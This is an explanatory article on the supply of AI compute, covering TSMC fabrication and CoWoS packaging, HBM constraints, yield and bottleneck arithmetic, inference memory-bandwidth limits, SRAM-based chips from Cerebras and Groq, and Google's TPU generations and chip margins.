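# In-house AI chips, TSMC's capacity and the supply of AI compute

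## How AI chips are made and what limits their supply

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the matrix arithmetic of AI models. Companies use these chips for training, which sets a model's parameters, and for inference, which runs the finished model to produce output. Nvidia is the largest supplier, with processors (GPUs) that descend from graphics cards. Google, Amazon and other large Nvidia customers now also design their own AI chips. An in-house chip is one that a cloud company or AI laboratory designs for its own use, usually with a partner, though it may also rent or sell some to others. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are the main examples. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, the five largest designers had together shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, about half of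 them Nvidia's.

Hardly any of these designers own a chip factory. Nearly all of them send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. US export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, so it relies on a separate supply chain; it accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025. The fast memory inside the chips comes from three firms: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A cloud company that replaces Nvidia's chips with its own therefore still relies on most of the same factories. Whether the switch adds to the world's computing power depends on what those factories are short of.

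### From design to data centre

To design a chip, engineers start from a list of requirements, write an abstract model of the circuit's logic, and use software to turn that model into a physical layout. This takes a year or longer for a leading AI chip, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. The layout has to suit a particular process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC's recent nodes have names like N5, N3 and N2, and smaller numbers mean denser transistors. The foundry gives designers a kit of rules for each node, so a company with a finished N5 design would have to redo much of the layout to move it to an idle N3 line or to another foundry.

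Some designers share this work with a partner. According to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), Google designs the high-level architecture of the TPU, while the chip company Broadcom does the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Amazon bought a design firm, Annapurna Labs, and also gets outside help from Marvell and Alchip.

TSMC then makes the processor (logic) part of the chip on wafers, which are thin discs of very pure silicon 300 mm across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, and etch away the material that the developed pattern leaves exposed. Hundreds of such steps build up the transistors and then the wiring above them. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, so the number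 of EUV machines in the world's factories ultimately caps the output of advanced wafers. Each exposure covers a rectangle of at most 26 by 33 mm, and the machine repeats it across the wafer. TSMC then cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. The yield is the share of dies or finished packages that work well enough to sell.

A logic die can do arithmetic far faster than ordinary memory on a circuit board can supply it with data. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of several memory dies stacked together, with electrical connections running vertically through the silicon. The three memory makers ship these stacks to TSMC, which joins them to the logic die in a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

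CoWoS exists because of two physical limits. The 26 by 33 mm exposure field caps a single die at 858 square millimetres, so designers who want more silicon in one chip must connect several dies. The organic board usually used as a chip's base has wiring too coarse for the traffic between those dies. *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely by engineers at SK Hynix, describes how the interposer, a layer of silicon between the dies and the board, solves this with very dense, short wires. It also explains that designers can't keep adding memory stacks, because each stack needs a wide connection along the edge of the logic die and a larger interposer doesn't lengthen that edge.

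Packaging comes late in production, and mistakes there are expensive. When a CoWoS package fails, manufacturers usually have to scrap the working logic die and memory attached to it.

The finished packages go onto boards and into servers, which companies such as Dell and Supermicro often assemble. An AI data centre also needs network switches, ordinary processors, storage, cooling, power equipment and a building, and chips can sit unused for some time after delivery.

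### Weeks for a chip, years for a factory

In its estimates of chip supply, Epoch AI assumes that TSMC fabricates the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. The memory must be available by the time packaging begins. A separate quarterly model by Epoch AI places the logic step 10 weeks before shipment, measured from the completion of the wafer. These are typical durations from industry sources, and actual durations vary by chip and quarter.

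A factory takes much longer to build. TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. Packaging can expand faster, and TSMC nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity in 2025. If demand jumps in January and TSMC has spare equipment, it can ship more chips by early summer. Without spare equipment, customers may wait a year or two for more packaging, and perhaps three or four for a new wafer factory. Shortages of AI chips occur mostly because buyers can change their orders faster than suppliers can add capacity.

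### How many chips a wafer yields

The standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

$$N \approx \frac{\pi d^2}{4S} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2S}}$$

where *d* is the wafer's diameter and *S* the area of one die. The fraction on the left is the area of the wafer divided by the area of a die. The subtraction corrects for the incomplete dies around the rim.

Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a die of 814 square millimetres. For a slightly smaller die of 800 square millimetres, the formula gives 88.4 − 23.6 = 64.8, or 64 whole dies on a 300 mm wafer. If the outermost 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, as Epoch AI assumes, the count drops to 61.

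Not all of them work. Suppose that defects land on the wafer at random, with an average density of *D* per square centimetre. The chance that a die of area *A* has no defect at all is then

$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

With an illustrative density of 0.1 defects per square centimetre, an 8-square-centimetre die has a yield of e^(−0.8), or 45%. That leaves about 29 flawless dies out of 64. Halving the defect density lifts the yield to 67% and the count to 43, with no new factory and no new wafers. (Real defects tend to cluster, which makes this simple formula somewhat pessimistic for large dies.)

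The yield formula also explains why designers split big chips into smaller pieces. At the original defect density, a die of 400 square millimetres has a yield of 67%, and 143 of them fit on a wafer. That makes about 96 good dies, enough for 48 chips with two dies each, compared with 29 chips of the same total area when each is a single piece. However, the split chips are harder to package.

Designers can also sell many partly faulty dies. The full H100 die has 144 identical processing blocks, but Nvidia sells the main server version with 132 active, so a die with a defect in one block can still become a normal product. At the defect density above, 45% of dies have no defects and another 36% have exactly one. If Nvidia could switch off the affected block in every die with one defect, it could sell 81% of dies. The true figure would be lower because some defects hit parts that have no spare.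 Epoch AI puts typical die yields at advanced nodes between 50% and 85%, with lower yields for larger dies.

Epoch AI calculates the number of wafers needed by dividing the number of chips by the product of dies per wafer, die yield and packaging yield. With 64 dies per wafer, a die yield of 70% and a packaging yield of 97%, a million single-die chips take about 23,000 logic wafers.

The same arithmetic works for packaging, which also runs on 300 mm wafers. The interposer has to hold both the logic die and the memory, so an 800-square-millimetre die with six HBM stacks of 11 by 11 mm each needs at least 1,526 square millimetres of interposer. Only about 29 pieces of that size fit on a wafer, so the million chips take some 35,500 packaging wafers. At Epoch AI's estimated rates for the end of 2025, that is about half a month of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, while the logic dies for the same chips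 take only about an eighth of a month of its 5-nanometre wafer output.

### The scarcest input sets the output

Every chip needs all of its parts. If one chip takes *a* logic wafers, *b* packaging wafers and *c* units of HBM, then the number of chips that suppliers can complete in a month is

$$\text{output} = \min\left(\frac{\text{logic wafers}}{a},\ \frac{\text{packaging wafers}}{b},\ \frac{\text{HBM}}{c}\right)$$

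The input with the smallest quotient is the binding constraint, so increasing the supply of any other input doesn't raise total output. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| Input | Monthly supply | Need per chip | Chips it would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 5,000 | 1/40 of a wafer | 200,000 |
| Packaging wafers | 4,000 | 1/25 of a wafer | 100,000 |
| HBM stacks | 900,000 | 6 stacks | 150,000 |

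Packaging limits output to 100,000 chips. Doubling the logic wafers to 10,000 would provide enough dies for 400,000 chips, but output would stay at 100,000 and the extra dies would sit in storage. Doubling the packaging wafers would raise output only to 150,000, because memory would then be the limit. In practice, a shortage tends to move from one input to the next in this way as suppliers expand whichever part is scarce.

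Suppose a cloud company introduces an in-house chip that performs as well as Nvidia's and needs the same package. Every packaging wafer the company gets is one that Nvidia doesn't, so total output stays at 100,000 chips and only the distribution of computing power changes. The total can rise in two ways. The new chip might provide more computing power per packaging wafer. If 30 of them fit on a wafer that holds 25 of Nvidia's, and the new chip took over all production, output would be 120,000. Or the new customer's money might lead TSMC to build packaging lines that it would not otherwise have built.

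### Hard and soft shortages

The minimum formula is too strict in treating the supply of every input as fixed, because some factories also serve customers outside AI. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines make phone and laptop processors too, and Epoch AI estimates that Apple alone probably took more 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 than Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon combined. Those four took about a tenth of the world's advanced logic wafers that year. When such an input runs short, AI companies can outbid phone makers for a larger allocation (the share of scarce capacity that a supplier promises to one customer). This kind of shortage is soft, meaning that it raises prices and pushes out other buyers before it stops growth in AI chip production.

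AI companies can afford to bid much more for wafers. A 5-nanometre wafer costs about 17,500 dollars and yields 45 saleable dies the size of an H100's, so each logic die costs roughly 390 dollars to fabricate. Nvidia has sold chips of the H100's generation for about 25,000 dollars each on average, as You and colleagues calculate from figures that its chief executive gave. If TSMC doubled its wafer price, the extra cost would be less than 2% of what the customer pays. In a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, Akimitsu (2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*) argues more generally that an upstream input is such a small part of the final cost that a higher price barely matters, and that the real danger is losing the input altogether.

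AI chip designers can gain only so much capacity by outbidding other customers. Apple can also pay a great deal for wafers, and TSMC promises much of its capacity in advance, so allocations shift over quarters. For CoWoS, there are few other customers to outbid, because high-end AI chips are its main use and the four big designers already took over 90% of it in 2025, by one of Epoch AI's estimates. A CoWoS shortage is therefore close to a hard limit until TSMC installs more equipment.

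HBM is between a hard and a soft limit. AI chips use nearly all of it, but its makers also produce memory for phones, cars and game consoles, and can switch some of that production to HBM. Epoch AI reports that AI demand drove up prices in all of these industries in 2025, which is how a soft shortage affects other buyers. EUV machines are a hard limit on the total number of advanced wafers, but only a soft limit on the number that go to AI, because AI chips can take wafers from other products.

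A wafer shortage can become more limiting as AI companies take a larger share of advanced wafers. If they raise their share from a tenth to a half, they get five times as many wafers without any new factories. Once they have half, taking all the rest would only double their supply.

### Counting different chips in one unit

Adding up Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips requires a common unit, since one chip may do many times the work of another. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it by peak speed on calculations with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that AI developers now use widely. It divides a chip's rated 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a ratio of about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's data, the ratio is about 0.2 for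 Google's older TPU v5e and about 0.15 for the H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules for China.

This is a far better measure than a plain count of chips, but Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy. It is based on specifications, while the speed users get depends on software, the links between chips and especially memory. Nvidia's H100 and H200, for example, each count as one H100-equivalent. According to the think tank IFP, both contain one logic die of the same design, but the H200 performs better at inference because it has more and newer HBM. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 80 gigabytes of memory and 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100, against 141 gigabytes and 4.8 terabytes per second for the H200. The H20 is an even odder case, since its memory is both larger and faster than the H100's.

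This difference grows over time. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Using this index, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A forecast in H100-equivalents can therefore be right about arithmetic capacity but well off about how much AI work the chips can do.

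Counting chips in H100-equivalents can also hide how much scarce memory they use. An H200 has 76% more HBM capacity than an H100 but still counts as one H100-equivalent. In a memory shortage, a designer who cared only about maximizing H100-equivalents would build chips with as little memory as possible, and many of them would be poor at inference.

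## Why inference favours different chips from training

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A chip handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on all those before it.

During both prefill and decode, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. During prefill, it can apply each fetched parameter to every token of the prompt, so with a prompt of 8,000 tokens it uses each parameter 8,000 times per fetch. During decode for a single user, it uses each parameter once per fetch.

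Applying a parameter to a token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. According to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, an H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory, or about 590 operations for each byte read. If a parameter takes up one byte, the chip must apply it to about 295 tokens before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Prefill usually processes far more tokens than that at once, so arithmetic speed limits it, while decode for one user processes so few that the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time.

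Training is more like prefill. The training text already exists, so the chips can process thousands of tokens in parallel for every parameter they fetch. Training chips need fast arithmetic, along with fast links, because thousands of them must keep combining their results. (Reinforcement learning is a partial exception. The model writes many trial answers, and during that part of training the chips are doing inference.)

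### The memory-bandwidth bound

To write one token for one user, a chip has to read every parameter that the token uses. This gives an upper limit on speed:

$$\text{tokens per second} \leq \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{active parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}}$$

A model's active parameters are those it uses for a given token. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, they are a small fraction of the total.

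Nvidia's B200 has a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second. Running a model with 100 billion active parameters of one byte each, it must read all 100 gigabytes for every token, so it can generate at most 8,000 ÷ 100 = 80 tokens per second for one user. Doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would not raise this limit. Storing each parameter in half a byte would raise it to 160, and splitting the original model across eight chips that read their shares simultaneously would raise it to 640.

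Real systems fall well short of the bound set by memory bandwidth when they serve a single user. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives the example of GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on a server with eight B200s. The server reads 64 terabytes per second and the model needs about 21 gigabytes per token in a 4-bit format, so the maximum is 3,047 tokens per second. The fastest conventional result in SemiAnalysis' tests of this model family was 256 tokens per second. A GPU runs thousands of small programs in sequence for each token, and starting and synchronising them takes a fixed amount of time. TileRT, software that merges these programs into one, reached 494 tokens per second on such a server, even with an 8-bit version of the model that needs twice the memory traffic.

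Speculative decoding is also a way around the bound. A small, fast model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all in a single pass, so reading the parameters once can produce several tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the gain at about threefold for decode and 1.6 to 2 times for a whole request, since prefill doesn't benefit.

### Serving many users at once

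Operators usually serve many users in a batch, so that the chip reads the parameters once and writes a token for each user. But each user has a separate KV cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for all the text so far. The chip has to keep this cache in memory and read it for every new token, and users can't share it unless their texts begin identically.

If *W* is the bandwidth, *M* the size of the parameters in bytes, *K* the size of one user's stored context and *B* the number of users, then memory limits the total output to

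$$\text{total tokens per second} \leq \frac{B \times W}{M + B \times K}$$

The table applies this to a B200, which has 180 gigabytes of memory, and a model whose 100 gigabytes of parameters are all active for every token. The context sizes are illustrative.

| Users | Context per user | Memory filled | Tokens per second per user | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 GB | 101 GB | 79 | 79 |
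| 20 | 1 GB | 120 GB | 67 | 1,333 |
| 80 | 1 GB | 180 GB | 44 | 3,556 |
| 20 | 4 GB | 180 GB | 44 | 889 |

Going from 1 user to 80 multiplies the chip's total output by 45 and reduces each user's speed by less than half. Those 80 users fill the memory, so if their conversations become four times as long, the chip can serve only 20 of them, and its total output falls by three quarters.

Mixture-of-experts models gain less from batching, because different tokens need different sub-networks and a larger batch makes the chip read more sub-networks. Yoon and colleagues profiled one such model on an H100 and found that the chip's arithmetic units stayed below 16% utilisation in the mixture-of-experts layers until each sub-network had enough tokens to process.

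Very fast answers require small batches, which are expensive. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. Some AI companies now charge more for faster answers.

On a large enough system, the batch can grow until arithmetic becomes the limit. Epoch AI modelled a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. For *B* users, the arithmetic takes about 1.5*B* milliseconds and the memory traffic takes 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds. The rack can do both at once, by working on new prompts while it waits for memory, so the longer of the two determines the total time. They are equal at about 869 users, and beyond that a larger batch slows everyone down without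 raising total output. With 25,000 tokens of input, they are equal at only 130 users.

These are theoretical figures. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs, the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated bandwidth (which also reflects communication delays between chips). Memory therefore matters more in practice than it would if chips reached their rated speeds. With these corrections, all the GB200 and GB300 chips in existence at the end of 2025 could write about 20 billion tokens per second at 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million at 128,000.

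AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, usually have long contexts. SemiAnalysis' AgentX benchmark replays recorded sessions of coding agents, in which the median request has 140,000 tokens of input. Up to 99.2% of that input repeats earlier steps in the median case. If the operator has stored the context from those steps, the chip needs to prefill only about a thousand new tokens. Storing the context saves a lot of arithmetic but takes up memory for as long as the agent works. According to SemiAnalysis, long conversations strain HBM capacity enough that operators move some of the stored context to ordinary server memory or solid-state drives.

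### More HBM on each chip

Chip designers can respond by attaching more and faster HBM to the same processor. Nvidia did this with the H200, which differs from the H100 only in its HBM. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from the venture capital firm Wing VC, reports that the H200 has up to 1.9 times the H100's throughput on Llama 70B. That gain is larger than the 43% increase in bandwidth, probably because the extra capacity also allows larger batches. Google has also split its latest TPU into a training version and an inference version, the TPU 8i, which has 288 gigabytes of HBM.

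Only a limited number of HBM stacks fit around the edge of a logic die, so Yoon and colleagues propose removing the central processor. Their CASCADE design is a grid of 16 HBM stacks, each with small processors built into the logic layer at its base, so that every processor reads only the memory directly above it. The grid would have 44 terabytes per second of bandwidth, more than five times a B200's. In their modelling, cutting the speed of the links between stacks from 1,024 to 128 gigabytes per second lengthened decode by at most 4.2%. Links that slow can run over an ordinary organic board, so the design wouldn't need CoWoS.

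CASCADE exists only as a design, and its estimated decode throughput, up to 4.65 times that of existing accelerators, comes from modelling. It would also use twice as many HBM stacks as a B200, which could cancel much of the benefit in a memory shortage.

### Memory on the processor itself

The other route is to keep the parameters in SRAM instead of HBM. SRAM is memory that a foundry builds from the same transistors as the arithmetic units. It is very fast because it sits right beside those units, but it takes up a lot of silicon. One bit needs about 0.021 square micrometres on TSMC's 5-nanometre process, and hardly less on its 3-nanometre process. The cells for 100 gigabytes would cover 16,800 square millimetres, or about 20 dies of the largest size a lithography machine can expose, not counting the area for wiring or arithmetic.

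The American company Cerebras gets enough area by leaving the wafer whole. TSMC makes Cerebras' WSE-3 on a 5-nanometre process as a single square chip of about 460 square centimetres. Wiring crosses the gaps where TSMC would normally cut the dies apart. At the defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre used earlier, a chip of this size would have about 46 defects, so practically none would be flawless. Cerebras therefore includes spare cores and routes connections around the faulty ones. The finished chip has about 900,000 working cores, 44 gigabytes of SRAM and 21,000 terabytes per second of bandwidth, according to SemiAnalysis.

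Groq, another American company, uses many small chips. GlobalFoundries made Groq's first processor, the LPU, on an older 14-nanometre process, with 230 megabytes of SRAM on each chip. Groq chose Samsung's 4-nanometre process for the successor. Groq's software fixes the timing of every operation before the model runs. This removes most of the waiting and, according to a tutorial from the cloud company DigitalOcean, makes response times very predictable.

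Both designs need many chips for a large model. The table gives the minimum number needed to hold the parameters, without any stored context.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Chips for 100 GB | Chips for 500 GB (Kimi K2.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 180 GB (HBM) | 8 TB/s | 1 | 3 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB (SRAM) | 21,000 TB/s | 3 | 12 |
| Groq LPU, first generation | 0.23 GB (SRAM) | 80 TB/s | 435 | 2,174 |

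Comparing chip counts understates how much silicon Cerebras uses, because each WSE-3 takes up a whole wafer. TSMC gets about 45 saleable dies the size of an H100's from a 5-nanometre wafer, and a B200 contains two dies of roughly that size. The three wafers that hold one copy of the 100-gigabyte model could therefore provide the logic for about 66 B200s. In exchange, memory bandwidth hardly limits speed. The formula would allow 210,000 tokens per second for one user, but other delays keep the actual speed far below that.

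Two large deals suggest that customers will pay for this speed. OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to take 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing capacity through 2028, and Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* lists Cerebras as now serving OpenAI's models. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its leaders in a deal worth about 20 billion dollars, without formally buying the company. Nvidia plans to pair Groq's LPU processors with its coming Rubin GPUs, according to *AI推理芯片市场碎片化* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The GPUs' HBM would hold long contexts, while the LPUs would speed up token generation.

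### What these designs add to supply

The same article gives shortages of HBM and advanced packaging, and limits on electricity, as reasons companies are moving work to specialised inference chips. Chips that keep all their memory in SRAM need neither HBM nor CoWoS. If HBM or CoWoS is the binding constraint and TSMC has spare 5-nanometre wafers, another WSE-3 adds to the world's computing power without reducing Nvidia's supply of GPUs. If wafers are the binding constraint, it displaces the GPUs that TSMC could have made from the same wafer.

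Groq's processors also don't use TSMC's wafers, so they can add to total supply even when those wafers run short. But they still need a foundry, and Samsung's 4-nanometre process depends on ASML's EUV machines just as TSMC's does. Pairing LPUs with GPUs also brings back some of the need for HBM and CoWoS, though each GPU may then serve more users.

The main argument against specialised chips is that they are less flexible than GPUs. SemiAnalysis argues that an operator can use software to switch GPUs between prefill, ordinary decode and very fast decode within hours, whereas buyers of specialised hardware have to guess the right mix when they order. Xiaomi and Z.ai already use the TileRT software to offer a fast service on GPUs. But TileRT handles only one request at a time on each server, and software can't raise a GPU's bandwidth. SemiAnalysis also accepts that Cerebras runs some models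 faster than any eight-GPU server could. Specialised chips therefore seem most useful for customers who will pay more for speed, and it's unclear how large that market will become.

### Measuring inference capacity

A WSE-3 and a B200 are hard to compare by arithmetic speed, and so are two generations of GPU. Epoch AI built its Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, to capture such differences better (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The index measures arithmetic, memory and communication, which limit prefill, decode and models spread over many processors, respectively.

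Li's growth figures, 4.6-fold for running agents and 2.6-fold for 8-bit capacity, imply that the average unit of 8-bit capacity could do about 77% more agent work than a year earlier.

Newer chips have advantages for inference that their 8-bit speed doesn't reflect. They can compute in 4-bit formats. Fast links within each Nvidia GB200 or GB300 rack also let its 72 GPUs share one copy of a model, which leaves more memory for stored context and allows larger batches.

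The size of the gap between inference capacity and arithmetic capacity is still uncertain. In its May 2026 model, Epoch AI estimated that total memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and arithmetic capacity 3.4-fold. It concluded that capacity to serve a fixed model would grow about as fast as arithmetic capacity, even with long contexts. The estimate covered one model on two kinds of Nvidia rack, so it isn't directly comparable with the index. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, measures inference capacity more directly. Its AA-AgentPerf benchmark replays real coding-agent sessions on a system and counts how many agents the system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed.

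## Google's TPU

Google built its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) to run trained models, and kept buying GPUs to train them. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young et al., 2017) describes how the project began. Google's engineers had discussed special-purpose chips since 2006, but the few programs that could use them ran almost for free on spare servers. In 2013 the engineers projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centres to run the speech-recognition models. Google then started an urgent project to build a chip that would run models with ten times the cost-performance of a GPU. The chip was running in its data centres within 15 months.

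The chip could perform 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second and drew about 40 watts when busy. Jouppi and colleagues tested it on six models that represented 95% of Google's inference work. On average it ran them 15 to 30 times faster than an Nvidia K80 GPU or an Intel server processor of the same period. Google tested its own chip on its own models, so the advantage may have been smaller on other models. Part of the advantage came from using 8-bit whole numbers, because multiplying them can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of 16-bit floating-point multiplication.

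### How a systolic array multiplies matrices

Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying lists of inputs by large tables of parameters, or weights. The first TPU did this with a systolic array, a 256-by-256 grid of cells that each performed one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle.

Before a calculation, the chip loads one weight into each cell, where it stays. Inputs enter from the left, with each row starting one cycle after the row above. In every cycle, a cell multiplies its input by its weight and adds the running total from the cell above. It then passes the new total down and the input to the right, and the finished totals come out at the bottom.

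For example, a four-cell grid could have weights 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. For the inputs 5 and 6, the answers should be 5×1 + 6×3 = 23 and 5×2 + 6×4 = 34.

| Cycle | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5×1 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | next inputs | 5×2 = 10 | 5 + 6×3 = **23** | idle |
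| 3 | next inputs | next inputs | next inputs | 10 + 6×4 = **34** |

A second pair of inputs can follow one cycle behind the first, so after a short start-up every cell is busy. In the full-size array, the chip reads each input from its on-chip memory once and uses it in 256 columns. This saves a lot of power, because reading from a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than the arithmetic.

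A GPU has many small programmable processors, which can run almost any program that splits into parallel parts. They need circuits to fetch instructions, cache data likely to be needed soon and switch between tasks. The first TPU left out nearly all of these circuits. It had about a dozen instructions, which the host server sent to it, and its control circuits took up only 2% of the die. Software had to set in advance where each piece of data would go. This design made the chip's response times very predictable, which suits a service with users waiting.

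Much of the array can go unused when a table of weights doesn't match its dimensions. A 300-by-300 table needs four loads of the 256-by-256 array, and on average only 34% of the cells hold useful numbers. The first TPU also couldn't skip multiplications by zero.

Like the H100 during decode, the TPU needed large batches to keep its arithmetic units busy. Its external memory delivered only 34 gigabytes per second, so the array could process about 1,350 lists of inputs in the time it took to fetch the weights for one full grid. The most common type of model on Google's TPUs used each weight at most 200 times per fetch, which limited it to about 15% of the chip's peak speed. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the K80's faster memory would have tripled the TPU's actual speed. Memory bandwidth was therefore already the main limit on inference in 2015.

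### Ironwood and the eighth generation

Google later added TPUs for training, and it now sells both kinds. Ironwood, the seventh generation (TPU v7), came out in November 2025. According to Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*, TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometre process and packages it with CoWoS. Its peak speed of 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second is close to the roughly 5,000 trillion of Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

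Google connects up to 9,216 Ironwood chips directly to one another in a system it calls a pod. TrendForce, a market research firm, compares the pod's 42.5 quintillion operations per second with 0.36 quintillion for a rack of Nvidia GB300s. The pod's total is higher only because it has 128 times as many chips. Its real advantage is that thousands of chips can exchange data over fast direct links, compared with 72 in the Nvidia rack.

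In April 2026 Google announced two eighth-generation chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Tom's Hardware reports that both use HBM3E memory and TSMC's 3-nanometre family, so they need the same kind of wafers that ran short in 2026. The specifications in the table come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), an article by two Google Cloud employees. The last row divides peak speed by memory bandwidth.

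| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| On-chip SRAM | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Peak 4-bit operations per second | 12.6 quadrillion | 10.1 quadrillion |
| Operations per byte read from HBM | about 1,930 | about 1,170 |

The 8i is a fifth slower at arithmetic than the 8t but has a third more memory capacity and bandwidth. That is a sensible tradeoff for decode, which leaves most arithmetic units idle. The 8i also has 384 megabytes of SRAM, three times as much as Ironwood, so it can keep more of a conversation's stored context on the chip, though its SRAM is still tiny compared with its HBM.

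Google also networks the two types of chip differently. The 8t uses a 3D torus, a three-dimensional grid in which each chip is linked directly to its neighbours and the ends of each row are joined to form a ring. In a grid of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, a message between the two most distant chips travels halfway around a ring in each dimension, which takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. The torus works well for training, where chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours. In a mixture-of-experts model, though, any chip may have to send a token to any other, and long routes delay the answer.

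For the 8i, Google designed a layout called Boardfly. Each board holds four chips, eight directly linked boards form a group, and optical switches connect up to 36 groups. No two chips in a system of 1,024 are more than seven hops apart. Gupta and Mugazambi say the layout improves latency by up to 50% for communication-heavy work.

Google also claims that the 8t delivers up to 2.7 times Ironwood's training performance per dollar, and that the 8i delivers up to 80% more inference performance per dollar. On an earnings call quoted in Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom chief executive Hock Tan described the 8i as at least comparable to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPU. Google and Broadcom both profit from sales of the chip. Tom's Hardware judged from the specifications that the eighth generation doesn't close the gap with Nvidia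 or AMD.

### Who designs the chip and who earns a margin

Broadcom was Google's only TPU partner from 2015 until MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, joined for the eighth generation. Accounts differ on which partner got which chip. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*, from spring 2026, assigns the 8t to Broadcom and the 8i to MediaTek. In September, Tan said the reverse, adding that Broadcom was already shipping the 8i while MediaTek was behind on the 8t despite starting earlier. Tan has an obvious interest in saying that Broadcom is ahead, but is unlikely to be wrong about which chip it ships.

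Google may be adding Marvell as a further partner. *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon* (Hart, 2026) reports an August agreement to design chips together, tied to a stock warrant worth up to 12.2 billion dollars. More partners should strengthen Google's position in price negotiations with Broadcom.

Those prices matter because several companies earn a profit on every AI chip. TSMC and the memory makers include their margins in what they charge for wafers, packaging and HBM. The company that orders the chip adds its own margin, which means Broadcom for most TPUs and Nvidia for its GPUs. A cloud company that rents the chip out then adds another. If a chip costs *C* to make and the seller's gross margin is *m*, the price is

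$$P = \frac{C}{1 - m}$$

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates Broadcom's margin on TPUs at 50% to 65%, with about 60% most likely. The evidence is indirect. The bank UBS estimated 55%, and Broadcom's CEO, Hock Tan, rejected a suggestion of 45% to 50%. Nvidia's overall margin on GPUs is higher, at around 75%.

| Epoch AI's estimates | Ironwood | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing cost | $4,600–5,500 | $5,700–7,300 |
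| Price to the first buyer | $9,800–14,700 | $33,000–42,000 (in GB200 systems) |

Ironwood costs Google about 5,000 dollars per H100-equivalent, based on Epoch AI's median price of 12,000 dollars per chip. The midpoint for the GB200 is about 15,000 dollars per H100-equivalent. Most of this gap comes from Nvidia's higher margin. A B200 costs about 6,400 dollars to make, so at Broadcom's 60% margin it would sell for 16,000 dollars, not much more than Ironwood.

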